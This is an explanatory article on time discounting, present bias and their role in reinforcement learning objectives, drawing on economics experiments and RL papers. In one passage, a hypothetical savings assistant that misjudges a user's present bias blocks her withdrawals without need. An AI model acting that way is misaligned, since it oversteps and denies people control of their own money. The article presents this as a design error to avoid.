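# Time discounting and present bias in AI objectives

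## What is time discounting, and where does it enter an AI's objective?

Time discounting is the practice of giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. A person discounts when she takes $100 today over $105 next month, and a government discounts when it gives less weight to a flood in fifty years than to the same flood next spring. Many artificial intelligence systems learn by collecting numerical rewards, and their designers usually discount these rewards, so that each counts for less the longer the system has to wait for it.

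The study of time discounting began in 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae published a book on why some nations save more than others. He named several motives that affect saving, including care for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined such motives into a single number, the discount rate. He did not claim that people choose by his formula, or that they should. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in their review *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002).

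Later experiments suggested that many people put extra weight on the immediate present, beyond any steady preference for getting things sooner. Economists call this present bias. An AI objective built from human choices or judgements may include this bias, so anyone who builds one has to account for it.

### Three ways to weigh delay

A discount function d(t) gives the present weight of an outcome that arrives after t periods. An immediate outcome has full weight, so d(0) = 1. If d(10) = 0.5, a benefit ten periods away counts half as much as the same benefit today. The discount rate is the proportion by which the weight falls each period, and the discount factor is the proportion that remains. A rate of 10 percent means a factor of 0.9, and a rate of zero means a factor of 1.

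Fields use the term "discount rate" differently. Economists often define a rate r through the factor 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 10 percent gives a factor of about 0.91, compared with 0.90 if the factor is defined as 1 − r. The two definitions give nearly the same factor at low rates. Computer scientists sometimes use "discount rate" for the factor itself, as Skalse and Abate (2024) do in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a mathematical study of what a machine can learn from the behaviour of agents that discount in different ways.

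Samuelson's formula is exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Each period of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, whether the period starts tonight or in thirty years. Delaying two dated rewards by a week each therefore doesn't change which one an exponential discounter prefers.

Hyperbolic discounting follows the formula d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A larger k means less patience. The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed this form in the 1980s. In an example from *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), someone who discounts this way would pay more to prevent a delay from today to tomorrow than a delay from day 365 to day 366.

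Economists often prefer a version that is easier to calculate with, called quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ (beta-delta) discounting, in which d(0) = 1 and d(t) = βδ^t for every later period. The formula multiplies the weight of everything after the present by β once, and by δ for each period of delay. It describes present bias when β is below 1 and reduces to exponential discounting when β equals 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to study altruism between generations, Jon Elster applied it to individuals in 1979, and David Laibson's papers of the 1990s led many economists to use it.

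| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 10 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting (γ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential (γ = 0.9) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.2) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.048 |
| β-δ (β = 0.7, δ = 0.93) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.0005 |

With these parameters, all three kinds of discounter give an outcome ten periods away about a third of full weight, but their weights differ at shorter and longer delays. The first period of delay reduces the weight by 10 percent for the exponential discounter, 17 percent for the hyperbolic discounter and 35 percent for the β-δ discounter. Moving an outcome from period 100 to period 101 reduces it by 10 percent, just under 1 percent and 7 percent respectively. The hyperbolic discounter gives the near future less weight than the exponential discounter does but the distant future much more, about 1,800 times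 as much at 100 periods, so hyperbolic discounting is not simply greater impatience. The β-δ formula resembles the hyperbola near the present but diverges from it further out, which makes it a poor guide to very long delays.

With a falling discount rate, a person can also prefer the larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller, sooner one when it is close. Skalse and Abate note that only a constant rate rules out such changes of mind.

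### Reasons to prefer sooner that have nothing to do with impatience

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate well-being to delayed well-being. Philosophers and welfare economists call the latter pure time preference and write its rate as ρ (rho). A person with ρ above zero would rather have a pleasant afternoon this year than one ten years from now, even if both were equally certain and she would enjoy both equally. Most choices that look like evidence of a positive ρ have other explanations.

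People may discount a future reward because it might never arrive. Suppose a promised reward has a 5 percent chance of falling through in each period. Its expected value is then multiplied by 0.95 for each period of delay, so even a person with no impatience will behave like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.95. If the risk is constant but she does not know how large it is, her discount rate falls as the delay grows. A promise that has already survived fifty periods was probably a safe one, so each further period of waiting adds less risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) cites this as a widely adopted rationale for hyperbolic discounting. If the risk per unit of time is λ, the chance of survival to time t is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over an exponential distribution of possible λ with mean k gives 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic formula.

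Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group a choice between 100 florins immediately and 110 florins in a month, and 82 percent chose the immediate money. Another group faced the same choice, except that each payment had only an even chance of arriving, and just 39 percent chose the immediate option. The sums and the delay were the same for both groups, so a good part of the immediate money's appeal seems to have been its certainty.

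People may also prefer money sooner because they can invest it. Someone who takes $100 today over $200 in ten years will end up with more than $200 if she invests the $100 at a return above about 7.2 percent a year. But as Frederick and colleagues point out, investment returns don't explain why someone with several thousand dollars in the bank at 4 percent interest would still prefer $100 today to $150 in a year.

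People who expect to be richer later have another reason to want money early, because an extra $100 adds less to a person's well-being when they already have plenty. Inflation is also a reason to prefer money early, since $100 will buy less in five years than it does now.

Several of these reasons can affect the same answer, as in a 1989 questionnaire by Uri Benzion and two colleagues. They asked respondents to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds, and to name the later payment that would satisfy them. The answers implied annual discount rates of 9 to 60 percent. But the respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, could earn interest, may have expected to grow richer, and had reason to doubt that an institute that could not pay on time would pay later. Frederick and colleagues think such factors could explain the answers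 entirely, without any pure time preference.

This distinction matters when designers give an AI a discount rate fitted to human choices. Part of that rate is an allowance for risk, so a planning system that already estimates how likely each outcome is will count the risk twice. Similarly, a rate that people apply to money because it earns interest is a poor measure of how much they care about their health at seventy.

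### How a learning system handles delay

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward function scores each step the agent takes. A delivery robot might get +1 for each parcel it drops off and −5 for each collision. The policy determines which action the agent takes in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

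More reward over what stretch of time? The usual measure is the discounted return, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a sum over all future steps:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the agent's next step, R₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. The agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0, acting almost entirely for the next reward, and gives distant rewards almost full weight when γ is near 1.

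Changing the discount factor γ can change an agent's behaviour even when the rewards stay fixed. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in the road where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ². This is 0 at γ = 0, because the agent ignores both later rewards, and 0 again at γ = 1, because the gain and the loss cancel. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, because the gain comes one step before the loss and so counts twice as much. The agent takes this branch at middling values of γ and the other branch at very low and very high ones. What such an agent is aiming at therefore depends on γ as well as the reward function.

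As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. This number equals the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step forever. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with imperfect models of the world, calls it the effective planning horizon.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, where that horizon is 100 steps, a reward 100 steps away has 37 percent of full weight, and rewards beyond that point make up about 37 percent of the total weight. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. Covering all but 5 percent at γ = 0.99 takes 299 steps. How much calendar time a horizon spans depends on how often the system acts. A hundred steps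 is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but more than eight years for a program that rebalances a pension fund once a month.

### Routes from human time preference into the objective

Discounting enters an AI's objective most directly when a designer sets the discount factor, γ. The designer may or may not choose the value to reflect a view about the future. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), discounting encodes an agent's time preferences, stands in for an unknown end time, and reduces the errors and variance that distant rewards bring into learning. A designer who chooses 0.99 because training was unstable at 0.999 still makes the agent give less weight to rewards a thousand steps away.

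Human patience can also enter an AI's objective through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) motivate the method by noting that people find it hard to specify their preferences, so a machine might infer them from what people do. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions, and the discount function is part of that assumption. If a woman keeps putting off a dental check-up, a program that assumes she is patient will infer that she cares little about her teeth, while one that assumes she is strongly present-biased can infer that she cares a great deal. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* points out that the programmer must either assume the discount factor or fit it to the data, and that a fitted value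 may reflect the method more than any discount factor the person actually has.

Chatbot developers commonly have people compare answers and then train the model towards the answers these raters prefer. Raters choose immediately, so advice to start a tax return tonight may lose to something more soothing, even though the user would be grateful for the advice by April. The rater may have present bias, or may have no way of knowing how things turn out in April. Only present bias is a time preference, but both lead to the same choice in the training data.

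Once a system is in service, users' choices also become evidence of what they want. Clicking on one more video at midnight is evidence of what someone wanted at that moment, while an instruction on Sunday to block video sites on weekdays is evidence of a plan. A system that learns mainly from clicks will get far more evidence of momentary wants than of plans, if only because people click more often than they write down plans.

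A person's discounting, the AI's model of that person, and the discounting in the AI's own objective need to be treated separately. For example, the user of a savings assistant may discount hyperbolically. If the assistant models her with a constant discount factor, it will mispredict her choices, and better data could correct the mistake. The assistant's own objective may give her well-being at seventy the same weight as her well-being at thirty. No data about her behaviour could show that this weighting is correct, because it is a decision about what the assistant is for.

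### The candidate answers

A designer could copy human discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement learning agent that acts on hyperbolic discounting, and cites evidence that humans and animals discount that way. The paper's aim was technical, but the design shows that copying is feasible. An agent built this way would value the future as people do, but it would also reproduce their changes of mind.

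Another option is to correct human discounting to a constant rate by keeping a person's general level of patience and removing the extra weight on the present. In the β-δ model, this means setting β to 1. The designer then has to specify the constant rate and justify treating present bias as an error.

With ρ set to zero, later well-being has the same weight as present well-being. A system can still prefer benefits sooner because of risk and interest. In reinforcement learning, a zero rate means setting γ = 1 for tasks that end and using an objective such as the long-run average reward per step for tasks that never end.

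The designer could instead let users decide how much weight to give the future, by having the system ask them or follow their instructions. This avoids imposing the designer's view on them. It works less well when a user's plans conflict with what they choose in the moment, or when many users with different discount rates share one system.

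## Do people really discount hyperbolically?

Experimenters have found since the 1970s that measured discount rates fall as delays get longer, in animals as well as people. They disagree about why. People may give extra weight to the present, doubt that later rewards will arrive, or find the questions hard and answer them badly. Each explanation has some evidence, and the results differ between choices about money and choices about work.

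### Pigeons and questionnaires

In 1974 the psychiatrist George Ainslie gave ten pigeons a key that delivered a little grain at once if they pecked it. If they left it alone, they got more grain shortly afterwards. Most of the birds pecked it on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then offered a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking that one kept the tempting key from becoming available. Three birds consistently pecked the early key, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. An exponential discounter would have no reason to peck the early key, because its preference between the two rewards doesn't change as they get closer.

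In 1981, Richard Thaler reported that people's discount rates fell as the delay grew. He asked people how much they would need to receive in a month, a year or ten years to be as satisfied as with $15 immediately. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, according to the review by Frederick and colleagues. These imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent with continuous compounding. Someone who wanted $20 after a month and discounted at a constant rate would have asked for more than $470 after a year.

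The review also compared discount factors across many studies. Nearly all of the change in discount factors with delay came from delays of less than a year. Among studies with longer delays, the discount factor was unrelated to the length of the delay. This fits the β-δ formula better than a true hyperbola, whose discount rate keeps falling.

Early experiments like these had two weaknesses. Experimenters often paid the immediate money at the end of the session but only promised the later money, so a participant who distrusted the promise, or disliked the trouble of collecting, would look present-biased. They also usually assumed that $20 is worth twice as much to a person as $10. If the second $10 adds less satisfaction than the first, this assumption exaggerates impatience. For example, a woman who is indifferent between $10 today and $20 in a year appears to have a yearly discount factor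 of 0.5, but if her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the factor is about 0.71.

### The convex time budget

In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (2012), Andreoni and Sprenger tried to fix both weaknesses by letting people divide money between two dates. In one decision, a student had 100 tokens, each worth 16 cents today or 20 cents in 35 days. She could take $16 today, $20 in 35 days, or any mixture, such as $8 today and $10 later.

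Each student made 45 such decisions. Andreoni and Sprenger varied the interest rate, the delay between the two payments (35, 70 or 98 days) and the date of the sooner payment (today, in 7 days or in 35 days). Changing the interest rate shows how readily a student moves money between dates, and therefore how quickly extra money loses its appeal to her. Lengthening the delay shows her general patience, δ, and postponing both payments by the same amount shows her present bias, β.

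The reasoning can be written as an equation. Let c₁ be the sooner payment, c₂ the later one, k the delay and r the interest over that delay. The student can choose any pair of payments for which (1 + r)c₁ + c₂ equals her budget. If she takes some of each, her best split satisfies:

u′(c₁) / u′(c₂) = βδᵏ(1 + r) when the sooner payment arrives today

u′(c₁) / u′(c₂) = δᵏ(1 + r) when it arrives later

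Here u′(c) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar, which shrinks as the payment grows. The two lines differ only by β. If β is below 1, the student chooses a larger sooner payment when it arrives today than when it arrives in five weeks, even with the same interest rate and the same delay between payments.

Andreoni and Sprenger also tried to make the two payments equally reliable and convenient. They recruited 97 undergraduates who lived on campus and delivered every payment, including same-day payments, by check to the students' own mailboxes. They split a $10 participation fee across the two dates so that every student received two checks regardless of their choices. They gave students Andreoni's business card and told them to contact him if a check didn't arrive. In a survey, 97 percent said they trusted that they would be paid.

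The students in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment discounted at 25 to 35 percent a year, whereas earlier experiments often found rates above 100 percent. Andreoni and Sprenger were surprised to find no present bias. They suggested that some of the present bias in earlier work may have come from people distrusting later payments or finding them inconvenient to collect.

### How immediate "now" has to be

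The mailboxes may also have removed some of the temptation, since a check that arrives by the end of the day isn't quite immediate. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested this with 494 participants in Nairobi. They sent all payments through M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money system, so sooner and later payments were equally easy to collect. One group received same-day payments as they left the session, and the other group received them near the close of business.

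The first group had a β of 0.90 to 0.92, meaning they gave later payments 8 to 10 percent less weight than immediate ones, on top of ordinary discounting. In the second group the reduction was less than 1 percent, so a wait of a few hours removed nearly all of the present bias.

This experiment also bears on an old objection to measuring patience with money. Since money can earn interest, a rational participant should take whichever payment is worth more at the bank's rate, so her choice would reveal nothing about her patience. The Kenyan participants instead chose a mixture of the two payments about 60 percent of the time, and most of those with substantial savings sometimes did so even when the experiment paid far more than the credit market. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found no significant link between shortage of cash and present bias.

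### Money and work

Someone who receives money today may not spend it today, but she feels the tedium of a task while she is doing it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore had participants divide dull tasks between two workdays, once in advance and again when the first workday came. This directly tests whether people change their minds. The researchers also ran a companion experiment with money. They found very little inconsistency over money and clearly more present bias over work.

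Most such experiments carry out only one of a participant's many choices, drawn at random, so each choice probably has no consequence. Reddinger (2025) tested whether this matters. Workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. They showed far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. Keren and Roelofsma had found a similar pattern with florins, as immediate money lost much of its appeal once it was uncertain. Standard experiments may therefore understate the present bias in ordinary decisions, which usually take effect.

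*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. About 77 percent of the estimates were below 1, but the average depends on the type of reward and the statistical method. The figures below come from the 2019 working-paper version.

| Average β | All studies | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by precision | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
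| Allowing β to differ between studies | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Corrected for selective reporting, regression method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Corrected, latent-studies method | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Corrected, most precise studies only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The corrections are needed because researchers who expect present bias may leave contrary results unpublished. Less precise estimates tend to show more present bias, but they would scatter evenly around the true value if researchers published every result. This suggests that some estimates showing less present bias are missing. Imai and colleagues call this selective reporting modest and conclude that β is close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for work.

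The figure for work is less certain than that range suggests. It comes from 24 estimates in nine studies, which showed stronger signs of selective reporting than the estimates for money, and one of the three corrections nearly eliminates the effect. The average for money is near 1, but Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid the "immediate" money by the end of the session than in those that only promised it by the end of the day, which agrees with the Kenyan result.

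### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Discount rates fall steeply with delay in questionnaires like Thaler's, even though present bias over money is this small. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue in *Complexity and Time* that much of the fall comes from the difficulty of the question. To value $50 in a year, a person has to combine a sum, a delay and her own patience. If she can't do this accurately, she may give a middling answer that changes too little with the delay, which makes her look very impatient over a month and surprisingly patient over seven years.

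To test this, the experimenters invented a task with the same arithmetic but no waiting. In the 2024 manuscript, they asked people to value, for example, $50 "shrunk" by 4 percent 12 times. They paid any earnings immediately, so patience was irrelevant and each task had a correct answer, about $30.64 in this case. Five hundred people did 18 of these tasks and 18 matching ones with delays in months, in random order. The delayed payments were hypothetical, so the experimenters could ask about waits of up to seven years.

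People undervalued sums that shrank only a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. With real delays, their implied annual discount rate fell by just under 6 percentage points for each extra year. In the shrinking task, it fell by about 5 points for each extra 12 steps. The decline in the shrinking task was 86 percent as strong as the decline with real delays according to the manuscript's text, but 89 percent when calculated from its regression table.

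Enke and colleagues then fitted the β-δ model to the shrinking task as if the steps were months. They recovered the correct δ of 0.96, but they estimated β at 0.85 when the true value was 1. An economist who saw only that estimate would conclude that these people had strong present bias, even though the task involved no delays.

People who undervalued shrunken sums also tended to undervalue delayed ones. The correlation between answers to the two kinds of task was 0.34 after controlling for the length of the delay. Enke and colleagues note that this is similar to the correlation between the same people's answers to identical delay questions several months apart.

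People are more impatient over two consecutive six-month waits, judged separately, than over one twelve-month wait, which is further evidence that they are insensitive to delay. No discount function d(t) should produce this, because d(12) equals d(6) multiplied by the discount factor from month 6 to month 12. The inconsistency was equally strong in the shrinking task, and among the delay choices it appeared only when people were unsure of their answers.

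### Uncertainty and harder questions

Enke and colleagues measured this uncertainty directly in a separate group of 645 people by asking them, after each set of choices, how certain they were that their true valuation lay in the range they had indicated. The researchers call anything less than full certainty "cognitive uncertainty". People reported it in 75 percent of decisions, and when they saw the same problem twice, they gave different answers 60 percent of the time.

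When people were uncertain about their decisions, their implied annual discount rate was 4.5 times as high at a delay of about one month as at seven years. When they were fully certain, it was only twice as high. Decisions that were both certain and consistent showed 10 percent of the decline found in the rest, so Enke and colleagues infer that error causes at least 90 percent of the decline. They found a similar pattern among 500 people choosing between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year.

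That 90 percent figure warrants some caution, because people who are certain and consistent may differ from others in ways besides making fewer errors. A comparison within individuals reduces this worry, since the same person responded less to the delay when she was less certain. But certainty also varies with the question, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the decline is due to error.

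Making the questions harder tests cause more directly. For 302 people, the experimenters wrote either the dollar amounts or the dates as arithmetic, so that $40 became "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7 to 35.2 percent, and the share of inconsistent answers from 60.4 to 67.2 percent. People became more impatient over short delays, and their discount rates fell more steeply. The harder wording always came with the time limit, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021), an earlier paper by two of the three researchers, participants distracted by an addition task also became more impatient over short delays and less impatient over very long ones.

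### What is left of present bias

Difficulty does not explain everything. Enke and colleagues also kept the delay between the payments fixed and moved both payments four to six months into the future. The question was about as hard as before, but neither payment was immediate. The implied annual discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points in the main delay experiment, 3.1 points in the group of 645 and 4.1 points with the vouchers. An exponential discounter's rate would not have changed. In the shrinking task, the corresponding change was a rise of 3.8 points, and the effect was no larger among uncertain people.

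People do seem to have some real present bias over money, but much less than the steep early part of the discount curve suggests. Enke and Graeber reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Allowing for cognitive uncertainty improved their model's fit twice as much as allowing for present bias, but they needed both to explain the data.

The shrinking task shows that errors alone can produce a hyperbolic curve. It doesn't show that the same errors produce all of the curve when people really wait, because different processes can produce similar averages. Some participants may also have misread "shrunk 12 times" as a kind of delay, even though they were told repeatedly that payment was immediate.

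The experiments also concern sums of money and restaurant vouchers, and a person weighing $40 sooner against $50 later must do a calculation. Someone who puts off a dull report until tomorrow, or lights a cigarette after swearing off smoking that morning, may understand the choice well. Enke and colleagues think their explanation might extend to such cases but say that testing it will take new kinds of experiments. In *Working over Time*, people changed their minds about the same tasks as the work came near, which a general insensitivity to delay doesn't readily explain.

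### What an AI designer may assume

A designer can expect people's answers about money to imply falling discount rates, but should not assume that the fitted hyperbola describes what people want. A savings assistant that fitted the β-δ model to a user's choices could estimate a β of 0.85 for someone who has no present bias but has trouble with arithmetic. It might then block her withdrawals to protect her from a self-control problem she doesn't have.

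No single value of β suits every decision. For money that arrives later the same day, a value near 1 is a reasonable starting point. The Kenyan estimates suggest about 0.9 for money that arrives within minutes, and the studies of work suggest roughly the same for unpleasant tasks, though with less certainty. These are averages, so an assistant should expect individual users to differ from them. None comes from choices like watching one more video at midnight, where the temptation may be much stronger.

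An assistant can test for present bias by keeping the delay between two payments fixed while moving both further into the future. It could ask a user to choose between $40 today and $50 in a month, and later between $40 in six months and $50 in seven. If she takes the $40 in the first case and the $50 in the second, present bias is a plausible explanation, though she may also trust today's payment more. The assistant should state sums and dates simply, repeat some questions to see how stable her answers are, and ask how sure she is. When Enke and Graeber showed participants economists' advice to be more patient, the uncertain ones were twice as likely to revise their choices in that direction. Whether an assistant should give less weight to any remaining present bias is a question about welfare that can't be answered with these measurements.

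## What happens to an agent that discounts hyperbolically?

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can make a plan, carry out the first step and then abandon the plan, even though it has learned nothing new. How much this harms the agent depends on whether it foresees its change of mind and can do anything about it. Some agents with hyperbolic discount curves never change their minds, because their discounting comes from a risk that they learn about as time passes.

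### The gym membership

To illustrate the problem, Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits +30. Each step takes one period. Instead of buying or exercising, the agent can go home, which has a reward of 0. Its discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1.

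At the start, the exercise is one period away and has half weight, while the benefits are two periods away and have a third. The full plan is worth:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

This beats going home, so the agent buys the membership. Now the exercise is immediate and counts in full, and the benefits are one period away. Carrying on is worth:

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

Going home is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to go home. An exponential discounter would not buy the membership and then skip the exercise. It buys only if its discount factor is above about 0.59, and once it has bought, it exercises if that factor is above about 0.53.

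Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways a time-inconsistent agent might behave. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A naive agent picks the best plan again at every step, always assuming it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

| Agent | What it does | Value judged at the start | Total reward without discounting |
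|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises, enjoys the benefits | +1 | +13 |
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 | 0 |

The sophisticated agent avoids the membership fee because it has foresight, but it still doesn't exercise. A contract that fines gym members 2 for going home could change that. After buying, the agent would compare −1 for exercising with −2 for going home, so it would exercise and never pay the fine. At the start, the plan is again worth +1, so the agent would pay up to 1 for the contract. An exponential discounter would pay nothing for it. Laibson gives pension plans with early withdrawal penalties as an example of how people bind themselves this way.

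Under exponential discounting, resolute, naive and sophisticated agents choose equally good plans. Skalse and Abate point out that under other kinds of discounting, it is unclear what "best policy" means, because the agent ranks the policies differently at the start than at the gym door. Telling a designer to make an AI discount as people do is therefore incomplete, because the designer also has to decide which of the three kinds of agent the AI should be.

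### Strotz's theorem

In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz showed that if an outcome's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind.

Consider a reward x that arrives after n periods and a reward y that arrives one period later. Let x = d(n + 1) and y = d(n). Both rewards then have a present value of d(n) × d(n + 1), so the agent is indifferent between them. After n periods, x is immediate and y is one period away, so they are worth x and d(1) × y. If these values differ, the agent now prefers one of the rewards. Making the other reward very slightly larger would then have produced a reversal, with the agent preferring that one at first and changing its mind later. A time-consistent agent must therefore still be indifferent, which means that:

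d(n + 1) = d(1) × d(n)

Since d(0) = 1, the weights must be 1, d(1), d(1)², d(1)³ and so on, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1). Conversely, when n periods pass for an exponential discounter, the weight of every remaining outcome is multiplied by the same number, 1/γⁿ, so the ranking of those outcomes stays the same.

The theorem gives a designer a reason to avoid a fixed hyperbolic curve, but it doesn't determine which constant rate to use. An agent that doesn't discount at all (γ = 1) is consistent, and so is one that halves the weight of a reward for every second of delay. An average of different constant-rate discount functions is generally not exponential, so a system that combines the preferences of patient and impatient users can also become inconsistent.

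Strotz's result means that an inconsistent agent can't count on carrying out the plan that looks best now. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes the usual answer in economics, which is for the agent to predict its later choices and plan around them, as the sophisticated agent does.

### How costly inconsistency can be

The naive agent in the gym loses only its membership fee, but *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that never collects a reward. It gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and ignores everything later. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3. At the second it plans to wait and collect 3/4, and it keeps postponing like this forever. An exponential discounter with γ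 = 0.9 would wait two steps and take 3/4.

This agent is an extreme case because its cut-off is sharp. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would take the reward of 1/2 immediately, because it values a reward of 2/3 one step later at only 1/3. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of cut-off, but Lattimore and Hutter say they seldom seem to behave this badly, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

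Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a discount factor, usually do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss, judged from the start, is limited by the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different steps. But they also construct a case in which the loss comes close to this limit, so small differences can add up over a long task.

Foresight prevents the endless delay but can leave the agent's behaviour undetermined. The agent with the two-step horizon should wait now if it expects to collect at the next step, and collect now if it expects to wait at the next step. It could therefore collect at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones, and it would have no reason to deviate from either policy, although one earns 1/2 and the other 2/3. Skalse and Abate show that hyperbolic discounting can also allow several sophisticated policies with different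 values, even in tasks that are certain to end. A designer could therefore know a sophisticated agent's exact rewards and discount function and still be unable to predict what it will do.

### A hyperbolic curve without a change of mind

Strotz's theorem assumes that an outcome's weight depends only on its delay. But someone who discounts a reward because it might disappear should revise her weights as she learns how large the risk is. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) derives a hyperbolic curve from an unknown risk of this kind, so an agent that discounts hyperbolically for this reason should also revise its weights.

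In his model, the person's beliefs about the hazard rate λ, the risk of losing the reward per unit of time, follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The weight she gives the reward is its average chance of lasting until time t, which Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, write as an integral over all possible hazard rates:

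d(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

If the reward is still available at time t, high hazard rates have become less likely. Updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule gives another exponential distribution, with the smaller mean k/(1 + kt). She still discounts hyperbolically, but less steeply than before. At time t, the weight she gives an outcome at a later time s is its chance of lasting until s given that it has lasted until t:

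(1 + kt) / (1 + ks)

In the gym example, suppose the agent discounts only because the gym might close, in which case it would neither exercise nor get the benefits. After buying the membership, it finds the gym still open. With k = 1, t = 1 and s = 2, the benefits now have weight 2/3. Exercising is worth −16 + 30 × 2/3 = +4, so the agent keeps to its plan. If it had used a weight of 1/2, it would have ignored the evidence that the gym survived its first period.

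| When the agent judges | Weight of exercise | Weight of benefits | Value of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/3 | +2 |
| After buying, without updating | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| After buying, with updating | 1 | 2/3 | +4 |

Lattimore and Hutter's general condition for time consistency explains the difference. It covers agents whose discount function can change with age. Such an agent is time-consistent if and only if, at any later time, its weights for the remaining outcomes equal its original weights multiplied by the same number. For Sozou's agent that number is 1 + kt, which is 2 after one period, so both weights in the table double when the agent updates. Without updating, the weight of exercise still doubles, but the weight of the benefits increases by only 50%.

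Attaching weights to calendar dates also satisfies the condition. An agent that gives full weight to everything before 2040 and none to anything afterwards will never change its mind. The resolute agent does something similar by keeping the weights it had on its first day. The drawback is that its starting date affects its choices forever. Suppose two resolute agents have k = 1 per year, and one started fifty years ago while the other starts today. Delaying a reward from today to a year from now reduces its weight by about 2 percent for the old agent and by half for the new one. The two could therefore disagree about the same investment despite having the same design.

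Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, separates risk from pure time preference. He proves that someone who updates correctly on having survived is time-consistent exactly when her pure time preference is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. Her overall discount rate can therefore fall with delay without making her inconsistent. Halevy notes that in all the experiments he knew of, people answered questions at only one point in time, so the results couldn't show whether they would later change their minds. The work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues later showed that people do change their minds.

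Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), object that Sozou's model can't explain such reversals. Their example is someone who plans in February to do her taxes on April 1, then puts them off until April 15 when the day comes. They are right that the model predicts no reversal. They also say it predicts that she will become more determined to do the taxes on time, but this doesn't follow, because the ratio between her weights for the two dates stays the same, so her preference should too.

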